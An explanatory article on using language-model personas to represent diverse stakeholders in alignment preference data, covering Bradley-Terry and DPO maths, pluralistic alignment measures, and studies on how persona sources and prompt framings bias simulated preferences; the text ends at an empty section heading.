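# Using personas to represent diverse stakeholders in language model alignment

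## Why personas are used to stand in for people

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text. Later training stages push it towards answers that people want, which is a large part of what the field calls alignment. Those stages need someone to judge which of two answers is better. Developers often pay people to do this, but these people are seldom a fair sample of everyone the model will affect. Some developers and researchers therefore get the missing judgements from a language model. They write a persona, which is a description of a person or role ("a retired nurse in Leeds who looks after her husband and distrusts apps"), tell the model to answer or judge from that standpoint, and then use the results to train or steer a model.

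A persona stands for a stakeholder, meaning anyone whose interests a model's behaviour affects, whether or not they use it. If a hospital drafts its discharge letters with a language model, the doctor is the user, but the patient who reads the letter and the daughter who acts on it may have more at stake, and neither is likely to rate the model's output. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular models.

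In the same literature, "persona" can also mean the trained character of the assistant itself. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) inserts first-person moral reflections into about a tenth of a model's pretraining documents to build the assistant's own persona, rather than to represent any member of the public.

### From a choice to a changed model

The training data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt and two responses, one of which is marked as preferred. According to Lambert, this format is used because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The preferred response can still be incorrect, since it only has to be better than the other one.

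To train on such choices, a developer needs some account of how they come about. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of someone preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

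The probability that one response is chosen over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, each response wins half the time. A response that is one point ahead wins 73 per cent of the time, and one that is two points ahead wins 88 per cent. The formula can also be used to calculate the difference in rewards from the win rate. A response that wins 60 per cent of its comparisons must be ahead by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points.

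Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older way of using these choices. The developer first trains a reward model, often a copy of the language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. For each pair, training reduces the loss $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the reward of the preferred response and $r_l$ that of the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 when the rewards are equal and 0.31 when the preferred response leads by one point, so training raises the preferred response's reward relative to the other's. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high reward, minus $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from its starting version.

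Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. They began from the known solution to that second step. The best model $\pi$ takes the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and reweights each response by its reward:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Solve this for the reward and it comes out as $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the language model's own probabilities:

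$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big), \qquad g = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $g$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely a response has become than it was in the starting model. Its value is $g_w$ for the preferred response and $g_l$ for the rejected one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) lowers this loss by raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, with the largest adjustments where the model's current ranking is most wrong. It has the same objective as RLHF but requires less computation. It also uses the same data format, which records the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response, but not who chose between them.

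### Sixty against forty

Suppose a user asks whether a frail parent should move into a care home. Response A recommends the home, and response B recommends care within the family. The labellers all understand the question and judge carefully, but sixty per cent always prefer A and forty per cent always prefer B.

If a developer pools people's labels and answer A beats answer B in 60 per cent of the comparisons, the best-fitting reward puts A ahead by 0.41 points. This accurately describes a mild preference in the labels, but optimising against the reward can exaggerate it. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, the odds of A over B become $1.5^{10}$, or roughly 58 to 1. The 60:40 split among people becomes a 98:2 split in the model's answers. At $\beta = 0.5$, the value they used for summarising text, the split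 would be 69:31. The model would reproduce the 60:40 split only at $\beta = 1$.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that with no drift penalty, the model always gives the majority's answer, even if the majority is barely over half. When the majority is that slim, the model switches entirely to the other answer if a few people change their minds.

Preference training is partly meant to do this. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model to assert it in half of its replies. When a question has a right answer, turning a modest majority into near-certainty can be useful. But training would amplify the majority in the same way in the care home example, where the forty per cent who disagree are not mistaken.

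Pooling also discards how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose each person in the majority prefers A to B by 3 points, and each person in the minority prefers B to A by 10. B is ahead by 2.2 points on average. But a person who prefers A by 3 points already picks it 95 per cent of the time, and a person who prefers B by 10 can at most pick B every time, so A wins 57 per cent of the comparisons and ranks first. With two responses, this amounts to a majority vote. With more than two, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard preference learning amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives a response points for every alternative it beats in each person's ranking.

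A developer cannot repair this afterwards from the same data, because a hundred people who are each torn, choosing A six times in ten, would leave the same record as the two firm camps. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) credits Qin and colleagues with the general result that pairwise choices from a mixed group of annotators cannot identify the types of people behind them, and that identification requires rankings of three or more responses. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) instead propose recording how long each labeller takes, because people decide faster when they care more. They prove that under a standard model of decision-making, this signal recovers the population's average preference from anonymous labels.

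A more obvious remedy is to keep track of who gave each label. With people, that means recruiting enough of every relevant kind and recording something about each of them. With personas it takes no extra work, because every label comes with a description attached. This is the technical reason to use personas, but it holds only if the training method uses the descriptions. A developer who writes sixty personas for one camp and forty for the other, then pools all their labels, gets 98:2 again. Whoever decides how many personas each camp receives has also set the 60:40 split by hand.

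### Where the idea came from

The term "persona" comes from software design, where Alan Cooper popularised it in his 1999 book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*. A design team invented a user with a name, a job and some goals, then asked what that user would need, so that programmers would stop designing for themselves. Such a persona helped designers imagine a user but could not answer questions, and if the team had the user wrong, the mistake was clearly the team's.

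Language models let researchers pose a survey question to a model that has been given a description of a person. In *Out of One, Many* (2022), the paper that set off most of the later work, Argyle, Busby and colleagues wrote a short first-person backstory for each of thousands of real respondents to American surveys, using recorded traits such as race, age, ideology, party and churchgoing. They gave each backstory to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and measured how likely it was to finish a sentence like "In 2016, I voted for" with one candidate or the other. They called the result a silicon sample. Using real respondents' traits matters because a model's training text doesn't represent groups of voters in the same proportions as a country's electorate. The survey provides the right proportions, so the model only has to predict what each kind of person would say.

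GPT-3's simulated vote shares were close to the respondents' actual ones. Mitt Romney's simulated share in 2012 was 39.1 per cent, against 40.4 per cent among the respondents. Donald Trump's was 43.2 per cent against 47.7 per cent in 2016, and 47.2 per cent against 41.2 per cent in 2020. Individual simulated votes matched those of the people behind the backstories in 85 to 89 per cent of cases.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks because the backstories included party and ideology, which together predict most American votes. Among strong partisans, agreement was 97 per cent. Among pure independents, whose backstories gave no such clue, it was 59, 62 and 53 per cent in the three elections, the last barely better than chance. Argyle and colleagues replied, fairly, that political scientists also find independents hard to predict. They claimed that a model could mirror the pattern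 of answers in a group, but did not claim that it could simulate a particular individual.

Meanwhile, AI developers had begun using models to label data. According to Manning, the publisher of Lambert's textbook, the earliest large-scale use of synthetic data in RLHF was Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. In this method, a model compares responses against a written list of principles. Lambert dates the general shift to the arrival of GPT-4-class models, the first that could judge text reliably.

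Personas build on this approach by replacing the list of principles with a description of a person. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) generated more than a million preferences with publicly available models. For everyday questions, they had a model judge pairs of responses on behalf of 1,500 personas that varied by age, gender and location. Their reasons were that training on pooled preferences may neglect minority viewpoints, and that collecting enough labelled choices from a wide enough range of real people is slow and expensive.

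### What personas offer, and the doubt about them

The most obvious reason to use personas is that they cost less than human participants. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at about \$500,000, delivered in weekly batches over six weeks, with much of the early data likely to be discarded. Argyle and colleagues ran all 15,626 of their vote predictions for \$75. These prices aren't directly comparable, because predicting a vote is a much smaller task than comparing two long answers, but the gap is wide enough to show that personas are cheaper.

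Personas are especially useful for representing stakeholders because they can cover people who are hard to recruit. A developer can write a persona for someone who would never sign up with a labelling firm, who speaks a language the firm does not cover, or who does not know the model exists. However, the model may not have accurate information about that person.

Personas also make it easier to collect preferences repeatedly. Preference data works best when the responses come from the model in training, or a close relative of it, so human labels become less useful as the model changes. Rehiring the same people for each new version is rarely practical, but a panel of personas can judge the new responses overnight, from the same descriptions and under the same instructions. However, the panel's judgments are stable only if the set-up stays the same. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using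 large language models* (2025) re-examined one of Argyle and colleagues' studies and got correlations with the human pattern from 0.23 to 0.84, depending on how the simulation was configured.

According to Manning, human labels are high in noise and low in bias, and AI labels are the reverse. Collecting ten times as many labels removes much of the noise in people's judgements, which scatter widely around roughly the right answer, but it doesn't help when a model's judgements agree on the wrong one. That may be part of why, as Lambert reports, the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic comparisons find that synthetic preferences perform about as well.

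When personas represent stakeholders, bias is the fault that matters most, because the method's value depends on whether a persona's preferences match those of the person it stands in for. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, insist that a synthetic persona is not a measured population. Whether the aim is to cover the range of views, represent one of them faithfully, or match how common each one is, someone has to name the real people whose judgements would show that the model is wrong.

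In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built a synthetic respondent from the survey record of each of 14,000 people in 28 European countries. They asked each synthetic respondent 15 attitude questions and compared its answers with the real person's. The synthetic answers from the two models tested correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for someone of that profile, compared with 0.44 for the real people's answers. The synthetic answers correlated at 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the individuals they were based on.

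A simulated retired nurse tends to give the typical retired nurse's answer, with less variation than real retired nurses show. That is good enough for some purposes. But suppose 60% of retired nurses support the care home and 40% oppose it. If a hundred nurse personas each give something close to the typical answer, nearly all of them could support the home, and the minority view would almost disappear before a reward model combines the labels.

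## Choosing whom to represent and writing their profiles

Losing the nurses' minority view is a fault only if the developer wanted the model to keep it. Before anyone writes a profile, the developer has to decide how the model should handle disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three options, whose names later work has largely kept. A model with Overton pluralism presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions a society treats as acceptable. A model with steerable pluralism answers faithfully from one stated perspective on request. A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as a particular population gives it.

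Wu and Bodhwani apply all three to the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. In their made-up city, 50 per cent of residents want a broad expansion, 30 per cent want an expansion with exemptions, and 20 per cent want to keep current access. An Overton answer describes all three positions. A steerable model, told to put access for people with limited mobility first, explains that priority and sticks to it. A distributional model asked the question 100 times recommends broad expansion about 50 times, exemptions 30 times and current access 20 times.

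The aim determines how many personas the developer needs and how they can go wrong. For an Overton answer, one persona per position is enough, and the developer doesn't need to know how common each position is. Wu and Bodhwani score these answers on coverage, the share of people's real views that the answer includes, and validity, the share of the answer's views that people really hold. If residents hold three positions on car-free streets and a model describes five, two of which match the residents', its coverage is two thirds and its validity is two fifths. Adding personas can raise coverage while lowering validity, because the model produces a view for every persona, whether or not anyone holds that view.

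Steerable pluralism may need only one persona, but that persona has to be right. Telling a model to answer as a wheelchair user will usually change its answer, and it is easy to mistake the change for success. Wu and Bodhwani propose comparing two distances from the real group $g$:

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_g, P_H^g).$$

Here $P_H^g$ is how wheelchair users answer, $P_0$ is how the model answers without a persona, $P_g$ is how it answers with one, and $D$ measures the gap between two sets of answers. Suppose 60 per cent of wheelchair users want exemptions, and the model recommends them 50 per cent of the time without a persona and 95 per cent of the time with one. The persona moves the model in the right direction but too far, so the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.35 and $\Delta_g$ is −0.25.

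Distributional pluralism requires the right personas in the right proportions. The usual measure of error is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's share of each answer and the population's. This distance can be small even when the model omits a minority's view entirely. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, people split 70, 20 and 10 per cent over three answers, and the model gives those answers 70, 30 and 0 per cent of the time, a distance of only 0.1.

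### Whose judgements decide

The reference population is the group of people that all of these tests use as the standard. It may be everyone in a survey, the residents of one country, or a subgroup such as women over 65.

The same set of personas can pass when compared with people across the whole population and fail when compared within each group. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size that favour an option at rates of 0.8 and 0.2, and a model that swaps the two rates. For example, the groups could be drivers and cyclists, and the option could be keeping current access. Across the city, people and personas both average 50 per cent support, so the total variation distance between them is zero. Within each group it is 0.6. A developer who checks only the citywide figure would see a perfect match and release a model that argues the cyclists' case when a driver asks for help.

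Checking smaller groups would catch this, but each extra division needs real people to check the personas against. Splitting a survey of 2,000 people by sex, six age bands and 17 regions makes 204 cells, with fewer than ten respondents in the average cell. At that size, a difference between two cells may be just noise, and a persona that reproduces it is a stereotype even though it matches the survey data. Wu and Bodhwani recommend also testing questions on which the groups agree, since a model can fail by inventing a disagreement there.

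Many published persona studies do not specify whom their personas represent. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed persona studies from leading AI and language-processing venues between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 27 (43 per cent) targeted an undifferentiated "general population", and only 22 (35 per cent) discussed whether their personas were representative.

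### People whom a demographic list leaves out

When researchers do describe people, they tend to use opinion-poll categories. Batzner and colleagues found that 25 of the studies included gender, 19 included age and 17 included race or ethnicity, but only five included disability. Five studies targeted an occupation and three targeted a healthcare population.

These categories suit questions on which whole populations vote, but they suit stakeholders less well because a person's stake often comes from their situation. When the hospital drafts discharge letters with a language model, one stakeholder is the daughter who has to read the letter and hand out the tablets. A developer who combines every age band with every sex and ethnicity will certainly get a 52-year-old woman, but those categories won't identify her as that daughter. Some stakeholders are outside the population altogether. A courier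 who lives in the next town has a strong interest in the car-free streets but wouldn't be included in a poll of residents.

Adding "nurse" or "carer" as another trait doesn't quite fix this. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a role carries responsibilities that belong to a situation and may differ from a person's lasting preferences. The same woman may want full clinical detail as a nurse on the ward and a single page of instructions as a daughter at home. A survey of nurses' opinions would show what nurses like, but to find out what the job requires, a developer needs its rules and records, and people who do it.

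An organisation can also be a stakeholder. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) treats an organisation's decision policy as the perspective a model should adopt, and distinguishes following the policy from merely reproducing its results. In one domain, models were about equally accurate in their outputs even though they differed greatly in how well their decision process matched the organisation's. This is a problem for persona labels because a preference pair records only which response won. A role persona could pick the right response for reasons the hospital would reject, and the training data would look the same.

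Batzner and colleagues recommend defining the task first, then the population, and only then the attributes. For the discharge letter, that means listing who writes it, who reads it and who has to act on it. Age and sex can be added afterwards, so that the daughters, for example, are not all the same age.

### Profiles from censuses and surveys

Census microdata, anonymised records of individual people, are the simplest source of traits for personas. Published census tables usually give each trait separately, so a developer who draws traits from them independently creates implausible people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, give the example of someone who earns \$500,000 a year and can't afford health insurance. Data that record how traits occur together avoid this problem, but they usually cover only a few traits.

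With such data, a developer can check the make-up of a set of personas exactly. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) does this for a million Korean personas released by NVIDIA, comparing their mix of sex, age group and province with official statistics. Against the resident register for April 2026, the share of any subgroup these traits can define was off by at most 1.81 percentage points, about the margin of error of a survey of 2,900 people. Against the 2024 census count of Korean nationals, the same personas were off by at most 0.56 points.

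Those references differ partly because of decisions about whom to include. The register includes Koreans living abroad but not foreign residents, and the census count of nationals excludes both groups. Korea had 1.93 million foreign residents aged 19 and over in 2024, about 4 per cent of the adults living there. A developer who uses nationals as the reference has no reason to write a persona for any of them. The NVIDIA set also starts at age 19, so it excludes children and 18-year-old voters.

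The developer can easily correct a mismatch in these proportions by giving some personas more weight than others, but weighting doesn't correct the personas' answers. Song and Hong call a demographic match necessary but not sufficient, since women in their sixties in Busan may hold quite different views from the personas that represent them. A census gives the number of such women but not their opinions, so the model has to generate those.

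Adding survey answers to a profile narrows that gap. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (Li and Yao, 2026) had OpenAI's model answer four health questions on behalf of 100 respondents to a Pew Research Center survey. Respondents split 51 to 49 on whether modern medical treatments are worth their cost. The model matched their answers to this question 59 per cent of the time when given 33 background facts about each person, and 75 per cent of the time when also given 30 answers about the person's health habits and beliefs. Accuracy on the benefits of childhood vaccines rose from 89 to 94 per cent, but giving every respondent the most common answer would have scored 90 per cent.

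The gain came from answers closely related to the one the model had to predict, which is the main limit on this kind of profile. A survey about vaccines supports a persona's view on vaccines much more than its view on discharge letters. Background facts alone gave little help even in predicting votes. For 2,882 voters in the 2024 American National Election Studies, Li and Yao got 61 per cent accuracy from GPT-4.1 and 65 per cent from an ordinary logistic regression. Their profiles left out party and ideology, the traits that Argyle and colleagues' results had depended on.

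Measuring people's values is one way to represent them on questions that no survey has asked. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, gave 959 Americans a standard 57-item questionnaire that scores 19 basic values, and picked 152 sharply different profiles. For each request for advice, a model rated the relevance of every value as 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers multiplied that rating by the value's importance to the person and put only the top two values into the prompt. The resulting advice expressed the person's priorities better than when the prompt contained the person's demographics or all 19 scores. They did not try to predict which advice the person would choose, which a preference label has to do.

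### Profiles from interviews

An interview can reveal events and reasons that a questionnaire misses. Li and Yao recommend the approach of Park and colleagues, who interviewed people about their lives and used the interviews to predict the same people's answers. Researchers call this kind of persona a digital twin. It draws on detailed evidence, but only about one person.

Profiles based on interviews are usually written as backstories, but so are profiles based on much less information. Argyle and colleagues based their backstories on survey records, but a model can write equally fluent prose from an age and a postcode. Readers can't tell the difference from the text, so the developer has to record what each profile is based on.

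### Profiles from past choices

People also reveal their preferences by choosing. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, turn a user's earlier choices between chatbot responses, often only 5 to 15 of them, into a written persona. The method has three steps:

1. A model sees a prompt and two responses, guesses which one the user preferred, and explains why. The method throws away explanations that led to a wrong guess. It repeats this on ten random subsets of the choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some choices it has held back.
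2. The model writes a persona from the surviving explanations.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the method runs the guessing again to find the past choices that are most useful as examples.

The finished prompt contains the persona and those examples. To see which part does the work, Ryan and colleagues tested them separately on users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and on participants in PRISM, an international study of chatbot preferences. They kept only pairs on which several judge models disagreed, so a score near 50 per cent is normal. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta:

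| What the judging model received | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Demographic details | not available | 53.9% |
| Written persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Example choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Written persona and example choices | 62.0% | 57.0% |

The margins of error are about 4 points for Chatbot Arena and 1.2 for PRISM. Examples of a user's past choices clearly beat demographics, which were no better than giving the model no information about the user. Adding a persona distilled from those examples brought no further improvement. A smaller model seemed to benefit from persona text on Chatbot Arena, rising from 53.7 to 59.2 per cent, though the margins of error overlap. An ordinary reward model, trained on thousands of choices by many different users and given no information about the individual, scored 71.5 per cent on Chatbot Arena and 63.5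 per cent on PRISM.

The personas may have been too general. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and Ryan and colleagues had a model judge whether each persona strongly matched its owner's statement. For the 70B model, 56 per cent did, compared with about 47 per cent when personas were paired with random participants. A persona that fits a random participant nearly as well as its owner will not distinguish their preferences when they disagree.

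Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had more success with a similar idea. One model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a short description of the values behind them, called a value profile. A second model, fine-tuned for the task, predicts the person's other ratings from the profile alone. Across four large datasets covering political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements, the profiles gave over 70 per cent of the reduction in prediction error that the original ratings gave, measured against a model that knew nothing about the person. Demographics helped much less, except with political opinions, where most of their benefit came from party affiliation.

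The difference in tasks may partly explain the contrast with SynthesizeMe. A rating of a hateful comment reflects the rater's values fairly directly, whereas a choice between two chatbot answers may depend on content, length or layout, and the label doesn't record which.

Value profiles also offer a different way to decide whom to represent. Sorensen and colleagues sorted people into clusters by how well each cluster's shared profile predicted their ratings. Two clusters kept 60 per cent of the usable information for the toxicity ratings and 51 per cent for the political opinions, and eight did about as well as a separate profile for each person. The clusters also predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. Eight personas drawn this way could cover more of the disagreement than a much larger demographic grid. However, the clusters kept far less of the information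 in the hate-speech and moral-judgement data. Wu and Bodhwani also warn that a cluster that predicts choices well may not match any real community. They suggest testing whether it reappears when the data are resampled, and asking people whether its description fits them.

Both methods start from choices that people have already made. They can get more use out of a few human labels, but they have no data for a stakeholder whom nobody has asked to choose.

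### Profiles that a model invents

For that stakeholder the easiest course is to let a model write the profile. Li and colleagues tested what happens as the model writes more of it. They built four kinds of persona for the United States, starting from 1,000 census-based profiles per state:

- Census-only personas had an age, sex, race and state. No model took part in writing them.
- For the next kind, a model added facts such as income, education and occupation, choosing from fixed categories. The makers of the PERSONA dataset had filled in templates in much the same way.
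- A further kind added open-ended traits such as political views and leisure interests.
- Descriptive personas were free-form portraits that a model wrote from the census facts.

Six open models wrote roughly a million personas in total, and Li and colleagues then had models vote as these personas in the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. The personas built only from census data came closest to the real results. Each added layer of model-written detail moved the vote further left, until the Democrats won every state in one 2024 simulation, in which Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and voted as them. The same shift appeared for 2016 and 2020, whose results were presumably in the training data, and when one model wrote the personas and another voted as them. Instructing the models to be neutral made no substantial difference.

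The effect went beyond elections. On 500 questions from Pew surveys, how closely the answers agreed with those of real Americans depended on the kind of persona, more on some topics than on others. On 20 questions the researchers wrote themselves, personas with more model-written detail more often chose the more expensive but greener car, the humanities over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Nobody had asked people these 20 questions, so the results show a shift but not how far the personas' answers are from real people's.

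The portraits suggest a cause of the political drift. The more a model wrote, the more positive and emotional the text became. Words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were common, and words for hardship were missing. Leaving out hardship may damage stakeholder work more than the drift does, because hardship is often the reason a person has a stake. For example, a confusing discharge letter hurts a carer with little support more than a cheerful carer with a supportive community.

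Two later results suggest that extra detail helps if it comes from people rather than from a model. Li and Yao ran GPT-4.1 on personas from the same collection for nine states in 2024. Census-only personas picked the right winner in eight states, while personas with added model-written facts did so in only five, even though the facts came from fixed categories. When the same researchers added real survey answers to the health profiles, accuracy went up. The census-only personas were not very accurate either. In California, 98.2 per cent of them voted for Kamala Harris, compared with 58.7 per cent of real voters.

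The direction of the error also depends on the model. Yi-34B, one of the models Li and colleagues tried, leaned strongly to the right. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same 826 completed personality questionnaires and had each model invent the people behind them. The people were 91 per cent female with GPT-3.5, 100 per cent male with the small Llama 3.2 3B, and 99 per cent white with GPT-4o. Across the models, they were about 30 on average and lived mostly in big American cities, and none was Muslim or Jewish. When the researchers raised every questionnaire's score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour, the share of non-binary people rose from 29 to 89 per cent with GPT-4o and from 3 to 97 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers know of no studies that link psychoticism to being non-binary.

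All five models are now old, and the study has no real population to compare with because GPT-4o filled in the questionnaires. The study does show what the models assumed when the prompt left something unspecified. It also shows that checking personas only against their own profiles is a weak test. When the invented people took the questionnaire again, their scores stayed close to the originals, so a developer who relied on this check would have approved them all.

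### Recording where a profile comes from

Batzner and colleagues turned their review of 63 studies into a checklist with six headings. Under *application*, researchers state the task and the setting in which people will use the model. Under *population*, they name the target group and the attributes they chose. Under *data source*, they explain how they made the personas and whether they reused someone else's; a third of the studies used an existing collection unchanged. Under *ecological validity*, they state whether the personas reflect the real users, what evidence the personas are based on, and whether the test resembles real use. The test did not resemble real use in 60 per cent of the studies. Under *reproducibility*, they provide the code and the complete set of personas. Under *generalisability*, they make comparisons across groups and describe their own backgrounds. None of the studies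 described the researchers' backgrounds.

Wu and Bodhwani would also have developers report which kind of pluralism they want, how the model's answers were obtained, and how many real people are behind each claim about a subgroup. These are mostly disclosure requirements, so a developer could meet them honestly with personas that misrepresent everyone. They also apply to a whole dataset, but the lines in a single profile often vary widely in quality, so it is more useful to label each line.

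### One daughter, three profiles

In the discharge letter example, the hospital wants to know whether carers like the daughter who acts on the letter would prefer one page that opens with a list of medicines or three pages that explain every decision. Here are three invented profiles of her, with the source of each line.

| Profile | Line | What the line rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Census record | Woman, 52, lives in Leeds, works part-time, gives 30 hours of unpaid care a week | Her census record |
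| Her own answers | Woman, 52, lives in Leeds, looks after her father | Her census record and an interview |
| | After his last stay she rang the ward twice to ask which tablets he should stop taking | The interview |
| | She compared six pairs of sample letters and chose the one with medicines first five times | Her recorded choices |
| | She cares more about knowing what to do than about knowing why | A model's inference from those choices |
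| Model-written portrait | Woman, 52, lives in Leeds | Her census record |
| | Warm and organised, proud of her family, active in her community | Nothing |
| | Sees caring for her father as a privilege | Nothing |
| | Likes letters that explain the reasoning behind each decision | Nothing |

The census profile is accurate but contains nothing relevant to letters, so the persona's choice will come from whatever the model associates with middle-aged carers. The portrait is the most vivid of the three and will probably produce a confident vote for three pages. That vote repeats a preference the model invented one step earlier, but it will look like any other persona label in the training data.

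The profile built on her own answers supports choosing the single page. Its weakest part is the inference about what she cares about, which the hospital can test by showing her a few more letters. Even if that inference is correct, it describes only one daughter, so the hospital has to ask more carers to learn how many agree with her.

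## Asking a persona what it prefers

Once the hospital has a profile of the daughter, it still has to decide how to ask about the letters. It can tell the model to answer as her, or describe her and ask which letter she would pick. It can ask for one choice, a hundred choices or a percentage. These requests are all meant to elicit the same preference, but models often give different answers to them, so a persona label depends partly on how the developer phrased the request.

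### Playing a person or predicting one

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared the main phrasings on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, work and government. They tested four models (Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) on 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Jordan or Spanish in Mexico. Each model answered every question under four framings, here in English for Jordan:

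- **Language only:** the question in Arabic, with no country mentioned.
- **User:** "I am from Jordan."
- **Role-play:** "Answer as if you are from Jordan."
- **Prediction:** "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?"

To score an answer, the researchers also needed a starting point. They used the model's answer $B$ to the English question with no country mentioned. If $R$ is the answer under one of the framings and $H$ is the spread of real answers in that country, then

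$$\text{directional alignment} = \underbrace{d(B,H)}_{\text{baseline gap}} - \underbrace{d(R,H)}_{\text{response gap}}.$$

A positive score means that the framing moved the model's answer closer to those of the country's people. Wu and Bodhwani's test of a steerable persona uses the same subtraction but compares two distributions, whereas here the model gives a single answer to each prompt. When the options have an order, $d$ is the average number of steps between the model's answer and people's answers, divided by the largest possible number of steps.

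Suppose the statement is that adult children have a duty to look after their parents, and in one country 40 per cent of people answer "strongly agree", 30 per cent "agree", 20 per cent "disagree" and 10 per cent "strongly disagree". When the prompt names no country, the model answers "disagree". That is two steps from the 40 per cent, one from the 30, none from the 20 and one from the 10, or 1.2 steps on average, so the baseline gap is 1.2/3 = 0.40. When asked to predict the answer of someone from that country, the model answers "agree", which is 0.8 steps away on average. The response gap is 0.8/3 = 0.27, and directional alignment is 0.40 − 0.27 = 0.13.

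The most popular answer, "strongly agree", would have scored only 0.07. The measure favours the median answer, and in this example no single answer can bring the gap below 0.27. A high score therefore shows that a model's answer is close to the middle of a country's opinion, but not that the model reflects how much people there disagree.

Wedgwood and colleagues got these average scores:

| Model | Language only | User | Role-play | Prediction |
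|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Prediction beat role-play for three of the four models. It did better in all 13 language-country combinations for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and in 11 for Qwen. For Claude it did better in seven, about what chance would give. Claude's answers moved further from its starting point under prediction than under role-play (0.209 against 0.192) but came no closer to people's. Even GPT-5.4's best score closes only about a fifth of the baseline gap of 0.343.

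Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that role-play elicits the model's own answer, influenced by the country in the prompt, while prediction asks it to predict someone else's answer. Their prompts may understate this difference, because all of them, including the prediction prompt, ended by telling the model to choose the option closest to "your view" if it was unsure.

The gains were largest on religion and in countries whose values differ from the model's default in well-known ways, such as Jordan, Egypt and India. For Great Britain, Canada and the United States, prediction improved GPT-5.4's score by only 0.010 to 0.025 and made Qwen's score worse. Questions about trust in institutions were hard everywhere. A hospital that wants to distinguish carers from patients in Leeds is closer to the hard cases, and its profiles would be much longer than a country name, so it can't assume that prediction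 will be the better method.

GPT-5.4 gave a usable answer about 97 per cent of the time under both role-play and prediction. Gemini did so 86 per cent of the time under role-play and 79 per cent under prediction, and it refused most often in Arabic. Counting each missing answer as no movement would lower Gemini's prediction score from 0.075 to about 0.059, below GPT-5.4's, and halve its advantage over Gemini's role-play score. When a persona refuses, its preference is left out of the preference dataset. If a model refuses mostly in Arabic, Arabic speakers will therefore have less influence on the trained model, although nobody decided that they should. The developer should count refusals separately for each group before pooling the answers.

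### Choices, probabilities and percentages

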